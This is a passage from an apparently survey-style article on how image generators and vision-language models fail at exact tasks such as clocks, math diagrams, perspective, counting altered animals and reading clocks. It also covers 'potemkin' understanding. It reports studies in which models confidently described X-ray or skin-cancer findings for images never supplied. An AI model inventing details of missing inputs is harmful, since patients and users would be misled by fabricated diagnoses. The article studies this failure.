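Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found a similar weakness by altering a model instead of its prompt. They first tested four older open models: Flux.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both hands were within 6 degrees of their correct positions on less than 1% of the clocks. The average error was about 90 degrees, the same as for a clock stuck at one time over a full 12 hours, so the requested time barely affected where the hands went.

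The team then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the angles directly. They used the clock rule to convert the time into two angles and entered each angle θ as the pair (sin θ, cos θ). This pair keeps similar directions close together, including 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are far apart as single numbers.

A small network turns these pairs into two artificial words, one for each hand, and the program inserts them into the prompt. The model learns what they mean from 10,406 clock pictures with known times. For part of the training, each artificial word can influence only the region around its own hand, but this restriction is absent when the model later generates a picture. A final stage of training discourages swapping the hands.

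Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which of three automatic clock readers scored the images, and human readers put it at 75%. It stayed below 1% when the team instead trained the same model with ordinary text prompts or supplied each angle as a single number. The form in which this model received the time therefore mattered a great deal, but it wasn't sufficient, since accuracy was only about 10% without the training that tied each artificial word to a region.

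The main test used times on the quarter hour. For 48 times off the quarter hour, accuracy was again 78% according to one automatic reader, but 51% according to GPT-5.6 and 47% according to Claude Opus 5. Either the image model is worse at drawing these times, or GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are worse at reading them.

### Models that draw the requested time

Two models in Cazzaniga's study, listed on the platforms as GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time correctly in every version of the prompt on both platforms. Without any drawing to copy, each made 54 pictures containing 162 clocks, and all of them passed. If the pictures are independent trials, a model that failed on more than about 5% of them would be unlikely to get all 54 right. Seedream 5 Pro came close, getting all 27 of its pictures right when the prompt gave the times in digits but making a few errors when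 it gave them in words.

These results show that at least some commercial image generators can draw a clock that departs from their training photographs, although Krea 2 and Flux.2 Pro fail to. This counts against any argument that the method of generating pictures makes the task impossible.

How they did so is unclear. The platforms don't reveal what happens to a prompt before the image model receives it, so a language model might be working out the hand positions first. That can't be the whole explanation, since other models were given those positions and still failed. The developers may also have trained specifically on clocks, because the press had covered the 10:10 problem since at least January 2025. Such training would be a good way to fix clocks, but it might not improve anything else.

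The evidence also has limits. Cazzaniga is an independent researcher, and each image model made only nine pictures per prompt on the first platform and 18 on the second, always with the same three of the 720 times that a 12-hour dial can show to the minute. The dials were read by AI models, which can misread clocks themselves. Nobody has yet checked by eye a random sample of the dials on which these readers agreed. Cazzaniga reports the stricter marking only for the image models as a group, so the hour hands in the GPT pictures may be less exact than a perfect score suggests.

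On the other hand, he released every picture and reading, so others can check them. He also reports that the worded prompts, which follow a method he designed himself, didn't help.

### Mathematical diagrams

Clocks follow one rule, which developers can train for. *MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 image generators more broadly, using 420 problems whose answers are pictures, such as an angle of a given size, a grid shaded to show a fraction, or the graph of a function. For each problem, a script traces outlines, finds lines and reads labels in the picture, then passes the picture only if it meets every mathematical requirement. The scripts' verdicts matched human markers' verdicts 95.4% of the time.

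Of the 420 problems, 350 ask for a plain diagram. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 53.7% of these right. The best open model, FLUX-2, got 11.1%. Here are the results for two generations of Google's and OpenAI's models, in per cent:

| Type of problem | Nano Banana | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 20 | 48 | 32 | 56 |
| Angles | 8 | 54 | 12 | 24 |
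| Fractions | 24 | 50 | 44 | 54 |
| Functions | 10 | 70 | 16 | 22 |
| Plane geometry | 64 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Sets | 10 | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Solid geometry | 24 | 40 | 24 | 28 |
| All 350 | 22.9 | 53.7 | 30.9 | 39.1 |

Each type has only 50 problems, and each model made one picture per problem, so differences of about ten points could be chance, but larger ones are less likely to be. Nano Banana Pro's accuracy was 60 points higher than Nano Banana's on functions but only 8 points higher on plane geometry. GPT-Image-1.5 nearly matched Nano Banana Pro on plane geometry but was 48 points behind on functions. Being good at one kind of exact drawing evidently doesn't make a model good at the others.

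Liu and colleagues also examined the types of error in the images. Structural errors in plane geometry fell from ten with FLUX-2 Pro to one with the stronger Nano Banana Pro. Errors of quantity were more persistent, and in the counting problems both models drew the right kind of object but the wrong number.

Each of the other 70 problems puts a plain problem into a realistic scene, with the same numbers, answer and checks. Of the 30 models, 19 did worse on the realistic versions, 7 did better and 4 did equally well. Nano Banana Pro fell from 30 correct pictures to 23, which could easily be chance, but GPT-Image-1.5's drop from 27 to 13 probably isn't.

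The scenery should matter less than this if a model firmly understood the relation it was asked to draw. But a busy scene gives any artist more to get wrong, and it may also be harder for the scripts to read, even though the researchers worded the prompts to keep the important parts visible.

The strongest models in that test date from 2025, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. In one informal trial for *GenOlympiad*, models had to draw three meshing gears with 10, 20 and 40 teeth after the smallest had turned once. Each gear had a red tooth that started out pointing straight up. Ten teeth pass each point of contact, so the middle gear makes half a turn and the largest makes a quarter turn. GPT-Image-2 drew the result correctly, but Seedream did not.

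The answer to the gear problem, however, is easy to put into words. The middle gear's red tooth ends up at the bottom. The benchmark's makers consider such tasks weak tests of an image model, because a language model can solve the problem and give the image model a simple description of the answer. An hour hand at 77.5 degrees is much harder to describe, which may be why spelling out the hand positions didn't help.

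In their survey *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that image generators still struggle with spatial reasoning even though their pictures look realistic. They add that evaluations often overestimate progress by giving more weight to how a picture looks than to errors in its structure.

*GenPuzzle* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, gives GPT Image 2 an overall score of only 29.41, behind Nano Banana 2.0 at 32.37 and Seedream 5.0 Pro at 40.57.

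One way to avoid the problem of turning words into positions is to have a language model write a program that draws the diagram, because the program can define the geometry explicitly. For example, to draw a circle that just touches all three sides of a triangle, it can calculate the centre as the average of the corners, each weighted by the length of the opposite side.

*Math-Vision Diagrams* (Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models that draw by writing code with two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, on recreating 2,920 diagrams from mathematics competitions. On a measure of how well the lines overlap with the original, where 1 is perfect, the two best code-writing models scored 0.095 and 0.089, while the image generators scored 0.079 and 0.077.

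These overlap scores are low for every model partly because a correct diagram hardly overlaps with the original if it is drawn slightly larger or further to the left. The scores therefore don't measure how many diagrams were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which drew by writing code, had the best overlap but produced a usable picture for only 70.7% of the prompts, compared with nearly 100% for the image generators. Some programs ran despite having wrong coordinates and produced a tidy diagram of the wrong shape.

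### Perspective and reflection

Perspective follows a rule as exact as the clock's. Suppose the camera is a single point and the picture lies at distance f in front of it. A point that is X to the right, Y up and Z ahead appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z). Now take a straight edge that starts at that point and runs in the direction (a, b, c). At a distance s along the edge, its position in the picture is:

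( f(X + sa) / (Z + sc), f(Y + sb) / (Z + sc) )

As s grows, this approaches (fa/c, fb/c), provided that c isn't zero. This limit doesn't depend on X, Y or Z, so all edges with the same direction converge on the same point in the image, called the vanishing point, wherever they start. In a picture of a straight street, the lines of the kerb, the windowsills and the rooftops should all meet there if extended.

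*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1 in which the parallel edges of a building point to several different spots instead of converging on one. The pictures come from older models and were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they can't show how common it was.

Such errors are easy to overlook because each stretch of wall looks fine alone and the mistake appears only when someone extends the lines. They should also add little to the training loss because, like an extra finger, a small error in the angle of an edge changes few pixels. Okumura and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that compares the edges pointing towards each vanishing point with those in the real photograph. To correct a generated picture, the user draws the building's proper outlines and the model redraws the area between the old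 outlines and the new ones. As with the clock diagram, the model fills in the appearance after a person supplies the geometry.

There is less evidence for recent models. Kashyap and colleagues examined 200 diagrams by hand and found solid shapes with inconsistent vanishing points, and hidden edges drawn as if visible. But they looked at code-writing models and image generators together, so this doesn't give an error rate for either. Bad perspective is also weak evidence about a model's grasp of space, since most people can find their way around a building they couldn't draw in correct perspective.

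Mirror symmetry is easier to score. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave image models a picture with a pattern on the left half and a blank right half, and told them to complete the reflection. The rule is the same for every pattern, since each point is copied to the same distance on the other side of the centre line. A result passed only if its two halves matched closely and the original half was preserved.

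GPT-Image-2 passed all 100 tests with circles but only 70 of 100 with symbols stacked in a column. A program that applied the reflection rule would do equally well on both. A model can complete half a circle by recognising it as a circle, but it has more to work out with a column of symbols. The column also has finer detail, so the failures may come from imprecise drawing.

GPT-Image-2 did well overall. It passed 95 of 100 tests with half-hidden Chinese characters, and 99 of 100 tests meant to confirm that it fails on intricate patterns and coloured backgrounds. AI systems that the researchers had assigned to look for patterns in the models' behaviour had proposed both weaknesses. In several text and image tasks, an estimated 40% to 95% of the patterns that such systems reported without statistical testing were false. People who collect odd AI pictures online face the same risk, because a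 few bad examples can look like a rule. The weakness with stacked symbols is more credible because it held up on 100 new tests.

### Whether success on clocks carries over

No one seems to have tested directly whether a model that draws clocks correctly is better at other geometry as a result. Güzelant and colleagues came closest by using the same encoding for a second task, drawing a given fraction of a round object such as a pizza. Their system was within 0.10 of the requested fraction 89.5% of the time, against about 20% for ordinary models, which is roughly chance. It also scored 84.9% on fractions it hadn't met in training and 88.8% on new kinds of object, so it had learned more than its training examples. But they trained the clock and fraction models separately, so their results don't show whether learning to draw clocks helps a model draw fractions.

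Comparing the same models across different tests gives some indirect, discouraging evidence. Nano Banana Pro was the best of the 30 models at drawing angles in MathGen, with 54%. When Cazzaniga gave it times in digits, it got only 3 of 27 pictures right across the two platforms. The tests aren't equally hard, because each of his pictures needed three correct clocks and the model had to overcome a strong default. Still, being able to draw angles in diagrams didn't guarantee that the model could draw them on a clock.

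Seedream 5 Pro, by contrast, drew the requested times correctly in all 27 pictures with digits. What appears to be the same model scored 96.15 on the Sudoku problems in *GenPuzzle* but 2.07 on the "spatial generation" problems. Its two rivals scored only 17.26 and 13.69 on the spatial problems, so these are hard for all three models and probably demand much more than correct angles.

An easy, direct test would be to ask the GPT 2.5 models to draw other kinds of dial. On a pressure gauge marked from 0 to 60 in equal steps around a full circle, a needle at 35 sits at the same 210-degree angle as the minute hand at 2:35. A clock that runs anticlockwise, or one with ten hours on its dial, requires a small change to the rule, and there are few photographs of such clocks to imitate. Drawing all of these correctly would be good evidence that the models can apply a rule about angles. If they drew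 ordinary clocks correctly but got the gauges wrong, they would more likely have learned about clock faces.

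## Models that report what a picture usually shows

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It can make the same kind of mistake as an image generator that draws every clock at ten past ten. If a picture shows a dog with five legs and the user asks how many legs it has, the model may answer "four", which is true of nearly all dogs but wrong for this picture.

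### How a model combines a picture with a question

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. It predicts each new token from all the earlier ones. To let it handle pictures, developers usually add a vision encoder, a network that divides a picture into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers of the same kind. The model then uses these image tokens and the words of the question to predict its answer.

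The number of image tokens limits how much detail reaches the model. In an example from *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B had to count the black squares in a grid. It received the picture as 72 tokens that each covered about 30 by 30 pixels, but the squares were only about 22 pixels wide. Its counts ranged from 52 to 64 over ten runs, and the right answer was 58.

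Many developers train the language model on text first and connect the encoder afterwards, while others train on text and pictures together from the start. Either way, the model learns from a huge amount of text that dogs have four legs. This knowledge and the picture can then point to different answers. A simple calculation shows how the knowledge can win:

odds of five legs after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

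The strength of the evidence for a fifth leg is how many times more likely that evidence is if the dog has five legs than if it has four. Suppose a model expects one five-legged dog for every 10,000 four-legged ones, and it detects a vague shape that is 100 times more likely to appear if the dog has five legs. The odds of five legs are then 100 to 10,000, or 1 to 100, so "four" is still more likely to be right. Training pushes a model towards answers that were usually right in the training data, though the model doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

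Relying on expectations about what a picture usually shows is often sensible. If a dog in a holiday photograph appears to have a fifth leg, the leg probably belongs to a second dog. Relying on expectations becomes a fault when the picture is clear enough to settle the question.

### Animals with an extra leg

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) measured this fault by altering pictures of familiar things and asking five models about them. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

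For the animal pictures, the team had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a side view of each and then added a leg. People discarded the unclear results, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each in three sizes. The team altered logos in a similar way and used code to draw the other five types of picture. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

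| Subject | What was different | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed rings, stripes, points or curves | 6.13% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Usual answer wrong in half the pictures | 50.87% |
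| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell that broke the pattern | 22.44% |

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. This shows that they had learned about the subjects, but not that they could count, because recalling that a puma has four legs gives the same answer as counting them.

Average accuracy across the seven types was 17.05%. The illusion questions raise this average because they have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets half of them right. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

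The models gave the usual answer, which the researchers had written down beforehand, 75.70% of the time. If they were simply bad at counting, their answers to a five-legged puma should also include many threes and sixes. Removing the background from the pictures cut the share of usual answers to 35.12% and raised accuracy to 38.14%. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped shoe, lowered accuracy by two to six points. Both results suggest that recognising the subject prompts the models to give the usual answer.

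Weak counting probably contributes too, since models that developers had specifically trained to count reached 36.02%.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether vision encoders lose information about the extra leg when they process the picture. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output did the leg-counting task with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was still there and the language model apparently failed to use it. But outsiders can't inspect the encoders of the five commercial models, so this result doesn't show directly where those models went wrong.

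Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the picture barely helped. Showing them examples of other animals with extra legs didn't help much either. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about two points. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, so not all of the questions are easy to answer quickly.

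The dot and tally grids show that a model can also pick up an expectation from the picture itself. The researchers invented these patterns, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But 43.45% of the answers about the odd cell gave the number that would have fitted the surrounding pattern.

### What newer models do with the same pictures

Zhang and colleagues ran newer models on this benchmark in November 2026. One of their pictures shows a wolf with five legs. They showed it to four closed models at seven settings in total, three times per setting, and only GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five". Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna answered "four" in all 18 of their combined runs.

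The wolf example makes the newer models look worse than they are. On a sample of 128 questions from the benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 62.8% right and GPT-6 Luna got 50.8%. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single powerful machine, got 74.7%. These scores are far above the 2025 average of 17.05%, but the comparison is rough because the sample may have a different mix of questions from the full benchmark. Comparing two versions of the same open model is fairer. Qwen3.6-27B got 41.9% on the test, and Qwen3.8-27B, its successor of the same size, got 74.7%.

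With 128 questions, each score has a standard error of about four points. The researchers didn't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models, so the best current score could be higher.

They picked the wolf and a few other pictures as case studies because the Qwen model usually failed on them. The pictures can't show how common such failures are, but they are useful for finding causes. The researchers had altered Qwen's weights in two ways. One change made the model divide pictures into smaller squares, which gave it a finer view. The other built in a counting procedure that tells the model to trust what it sees over the typical number. Here are the shares of runs with the right answer:

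| Picture | Original Qwen | Finer view | Counting procedure | Both changes | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf with five legs | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 21 |
| Bird with three legs | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 21 |
| Car logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 21 |

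The main problem with the wolf was that the model saw it in too little detail. The original model received the legs as 36 tokens and described an ordinary walking dog. When it received them as 910 tokens, it counted five legs every time. This fits the calculation above, since better evidence can overcome a strong expectation.

For the car logo, the finer view gave the model four times as many tokens for the rings, but the model still identified the car as an Audi and counted four. It answered correctly only with the counting procedure, and even then one run overcorrected and counted six.

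Over the whole sample, the finer view alone raised Qwen's score from 74.7% to 78.4%, the counting procedure alone raised it to 81.0%, and the two together raised it to 91.1%. The fault seems to be correctable, at least on the kinds of picture the researchers used to develop the changes, because a model that could only report what a picture usually shows wouldn't improve this much.

### Reading clocks

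Reading an analogue clock is the drawing task in reverse. A model has to find the hands, tell the long one from the short one and convert their angles into a time.

The hour hand moves as the minutes pass, so a reader can catch some mistakes. A model that mixed up the hands at 2:35 would read the hour hand as exactly on the 7, which happens only on the hour, and the minute hand as at about 13 minutes. No time fits both positions, so a reader who understood the rule would look again.

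On ClockBench, the best model score rose from 50.6% in March 2026 to 66.7% by September, while people scored 90.1%. The gap shrank from about 40 points to 23, but it is still large for a skill that schools teach to young children.

The close agreement between the AI readers in Cazzaniga's study doesn't conflict with these scores, because those readers only had to be roughly right and could agree by making the same mistake.

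A low score doesn't show whether a learned default caused the errors. Evaluators could apply the leg-counting test's method by counting how many of the wrong readings are 10:10. If the errors cluster at that time, the model is probably reporting what clocks usually show. If they are scattered, or match the time the clock would show with its hands swapped, the model more likely has trouble finding the hands or measuring their angles.

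### Describing pictures that aren't there

A more extreme test is to leave out the picture. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. One asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

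The researchers call this a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to something real. In a mirage, the model invents the whole picture and reasons from it.

They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named a disease more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model that behaves like this could report skin cancer instead of asking for the picture.

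Most people don't have melanoma, so these answers don't reflect the usual state of health. They may reflect the medical pictures that people publish and discuss, which tend to show a health problem. The study didn't test this explanation.

### What the mirage score measures

Models can also get many benchmark questions right without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues express this as a mirage score:

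mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model that gets 60% right without images and 75% with them has a mirage score of 60/75, or 0.8.

They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), Video-MMMU (educational videos), Video-MME (videos in general), VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine more broadly). The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

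The paper's own counts from a later step, which may come from separate runs, give lower scores for three of the benchmarks. Each cell below shows the accuracy without images, the accuracy with images and the resulting mirage score:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8%, 61.5%, 0.71 | 44.9%, 63.5%, 0.71 | 32.1%, 68.8%, 0.47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9%, 65.5%, 0.67 | 49.2%, 65.9%, 0.75 | 37.9%, 77.8%, 0.49 |
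| MMMU-Pro | 47.9%, 76.0%, 0.63 | 49.6%, 68.0%, 0.73 | 44.6%, 81.0%, 0.55 |

Asadi and colleagues write that models always got more from the text than the images added. By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. On MicroVQA, its text-only accuracy was 32.1%, and images added 36.7 points. The newest of the three models also gained the most from images on every benchmark.

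A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right without images and 75 with them has a mirage score of 0.8. The images must have turned at least 15 wrong answers into right ones. The model may also have used the images for the other 60 right answers, since a model that can guess an answer may still look at the picture when it has one. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture in 80% of its right answers.

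Guessing inflates the score as well. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in the test had yes-or-no answers, so a coin would get about half of them right. For a model with 75% accuracy, coin-tossing alone would give a mirage score of 0.67. One way to correct for this is to subtract the accuracy g expected from guessing:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − g) / (accuracy with images − g)

With 60% and 75%, the corrected score is 0.7 if each question has four options and 0.4 if the answers are yes or no.

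Some questions also don't depend much on the picture. Only 392 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions test perception, while the others ask for hypotheses or experiments. A medical case history may be enough to identify the disease without the scan. A good doctor could also answer such a question without the image, but would mention that it was missing.

Researchers removed the images from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small text-only language model on the public questions. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

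This result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence of an ability to read X-rays. The model had trained on questions in the same format, with about 573,000 in the public training set, so it could learn which answers tended to go with which wording. Its score therefore doesn't show greater knowledge of X-rays than radiologists have.

A common way to find questions that can be answered without the image is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the researchers simply left the image out. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asking a model to guess may therefore miss many questions that it can answer from the text. The researchers suggest that the model exploits hidden patterns only when it behaves as if it had a picture, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from its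 answers without examining its internal workings.

A proposed fix called B-Clean removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without images. This left only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

Such a low figure shows that the filter removes questions that models guessed correctly as well as easy ones, and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. If three models guessed independently and at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of five-option questions, so B-Clean would remove nearly half of a flawless benchmark. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend it only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and they don't claim that models never use images.

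### Noticing defects in generated pictures

*SalArt-VQA*, which asks questions about defects in generated pictures, includes a small check on the mirage effect. It removed 950 pictures and added "no image was provided" to the possible answers. GPT-5.4 chose that answer every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32.1% of the time. Claude's other answers matched the correct one for 19.6% of the pictures, so these questions are hard to answer from their wording alone. The explicit option probably made it easier for the models to report that the picture was missing.

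The main test covers 475 generated pictures with an obvious defect, such as an extra finger, and 356 real photographs. The 20 models, all from early 2026 or before, have to determine whether there is a defect, which part of the picture it affects, which box contains it and which description fits.

| | Defects noticed | All four answers right on defective pictures | Real photographs correctly cleared |
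|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 32.6% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 11.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 appears to treat every hand as normal. But it sometimes picked the right region or description for a defect it had marked as absent, so part of the problem may be a high threshold for calling something a defect. Sixteen of the 20 models detected fewer than half of the defects.

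Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and reported defects in about half of the real photographs. An expectation that pictures are normal can't explain these errors. The question may have led the model to look for defects and report them on weak evidence.

These differences matter because researchers use vision-language models to judge image generators, as Li and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro for their anatomy benchmark. Suppose 30 of 100 generated pictures have an obvious defect, and the models report defects in the other 70 at the same rate as they did in the real photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro would report defects in about 65 of the 100 pictures, and GPT-5.4 would report them in one or two.

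## Defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it

The models in the leg-counting test had learned how many legs a puma has, but they failed to count the legs in the picture. Language models can make a similar mistake without a picture, by stating a rule correctly and then breaking it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formally defined this pattern in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and tried to measure how common it is. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

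Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example about rhyme. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem to complete, with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", so the missing word had to rhyme with that, as "about" does, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

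A person who made this mistake would probably have misremembered the rhyme scheme or misjudged the rhyme. GPT-4o's other two answers count against both explanations, because it stated the scheme correctly and recognized that the two words don't rhyme. It didn't use this knowledge when it filled the gap.

### Interpretations and keystones

In the potemkin framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting cases. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules sort poems into haiku and everything else, while Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is just a fact. The formal version has four parts:

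- X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples.
- An interpretation is a function f that gives each item in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't.
- f* is the correct interpretation.
- F_h is the set of all interpretations that people can have, including f* and every human misunderstanding.

A keystone set S is a minimal set of items from X for which this holds:

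if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who gets the whole keystone set right must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways: as a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the researchers' definition), as one with 5, 8 and 5, or as any three-line poem. Only people with the correct interpretation will say that a 5-8-5 poem isn't a haiku, so that single poem is a keystone set.

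The test works only if the list of misunderstandings is complete. If some people think that any 17 syllables over three lines make a haiku, they will still correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem, because it has 18. The test then needs another item, such as a 6-6-5 poem, which they would wrongly accept.

Exams can be short because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would. For example, it might accept a 5-7-5 poem as a haiku only if the second line has an even number of letters. It would pass a test by correctly rejecting two poems that aren't haiku, but it would also reject many real haiku.

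Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if any human who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still misunderstands the concept, and each item it gets wrong is a potemkin. They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and humans can interpret concepts in the same set of ways, though it would be enough for models to have no interpretations that humans can't have. A model that scores 95% on a sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. But unless its possible misunderstandings are limited to those humans can have, the score doesn't show that it can use the concept elsewhere.

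The condition f = f* is very strict, because a single wrong answer anywhere in X violates it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to treating cognitive capabilities as all-or-nothing in this way, because any significant difference from human performance would then prove that a model lacks the capability. The framework is also more lenient towards people than towards models. It assumes that each person has a settled interpretation, so a person's careless slip doesn't count as a misunderstanding, whereas the experiments infer a model's interpretation from its answers, including any slips.

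### The potemkin benchmark

To measure potemkins, the team used definitions as keystones and tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as zero-sum games) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each defined all 32 concepts. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and judged 211 of 224 (94.2%) correct.

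The models then had three tasks:

- **Classify.** The model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. Some literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training, and economics PhD students wrote the games. For the biases, the team used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generate.** The model wrote an example under extra constraints. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
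- **Edit.** The model changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts that it defined correctly. Guessing gets half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the rate for that task:

classification potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

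A rate of 1 therefore means that the model did no better than random guessing, and a rate of 0.50 means that it got a quarter of the questions wrong. The rates for generating and editing are plain error rates.

| Model | Classify, doubled rate | Classify, share wrong | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
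| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The generation rates have standard errors of about 0.09 because each model wrote only one example per concept. Most of the differences between models on that task could be due to chance.

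The averages also hide large differences between subjects and tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL got every game theory generation exercise wrong, but Gemini failed only 17% of the literary ones. On psychological biases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples but got 31% of the Reddit classifications wrong.

Claude's results are hard to explain by a failure to understand the biases. The classification labels may partly explain them. Three experts judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and the majority verdict counted as correct. It is often debatable whether a stranger on Reddit is catastrophising, so some of the recorded errors may be reasonable disagreements.

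### Models that contradict themselves

A model with a consistent but wrong idea of haiku would write 5-8-5 poems and then judge them to be haiku, whereas GPT-4o in the rhyme example rejected its own work. To find out which pattern was more common, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance. The incoherence score is twice the share of examples for which the model's answer didn't match the original request. A perfectly consistent model would score 0, and random answers would score 1 on average.

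They also designed a more general, automatic procedure that doesn't need human labels:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions about the same concept.
2. The model answers each new question, then modifies its answer to introduce a subtle error.
3. In separate queries, the same model grades the answers. It should accept the original and reject the modified one.

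The potemkin rate here is twice the share of verdicts that differ from the expected ones.

| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate from self-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
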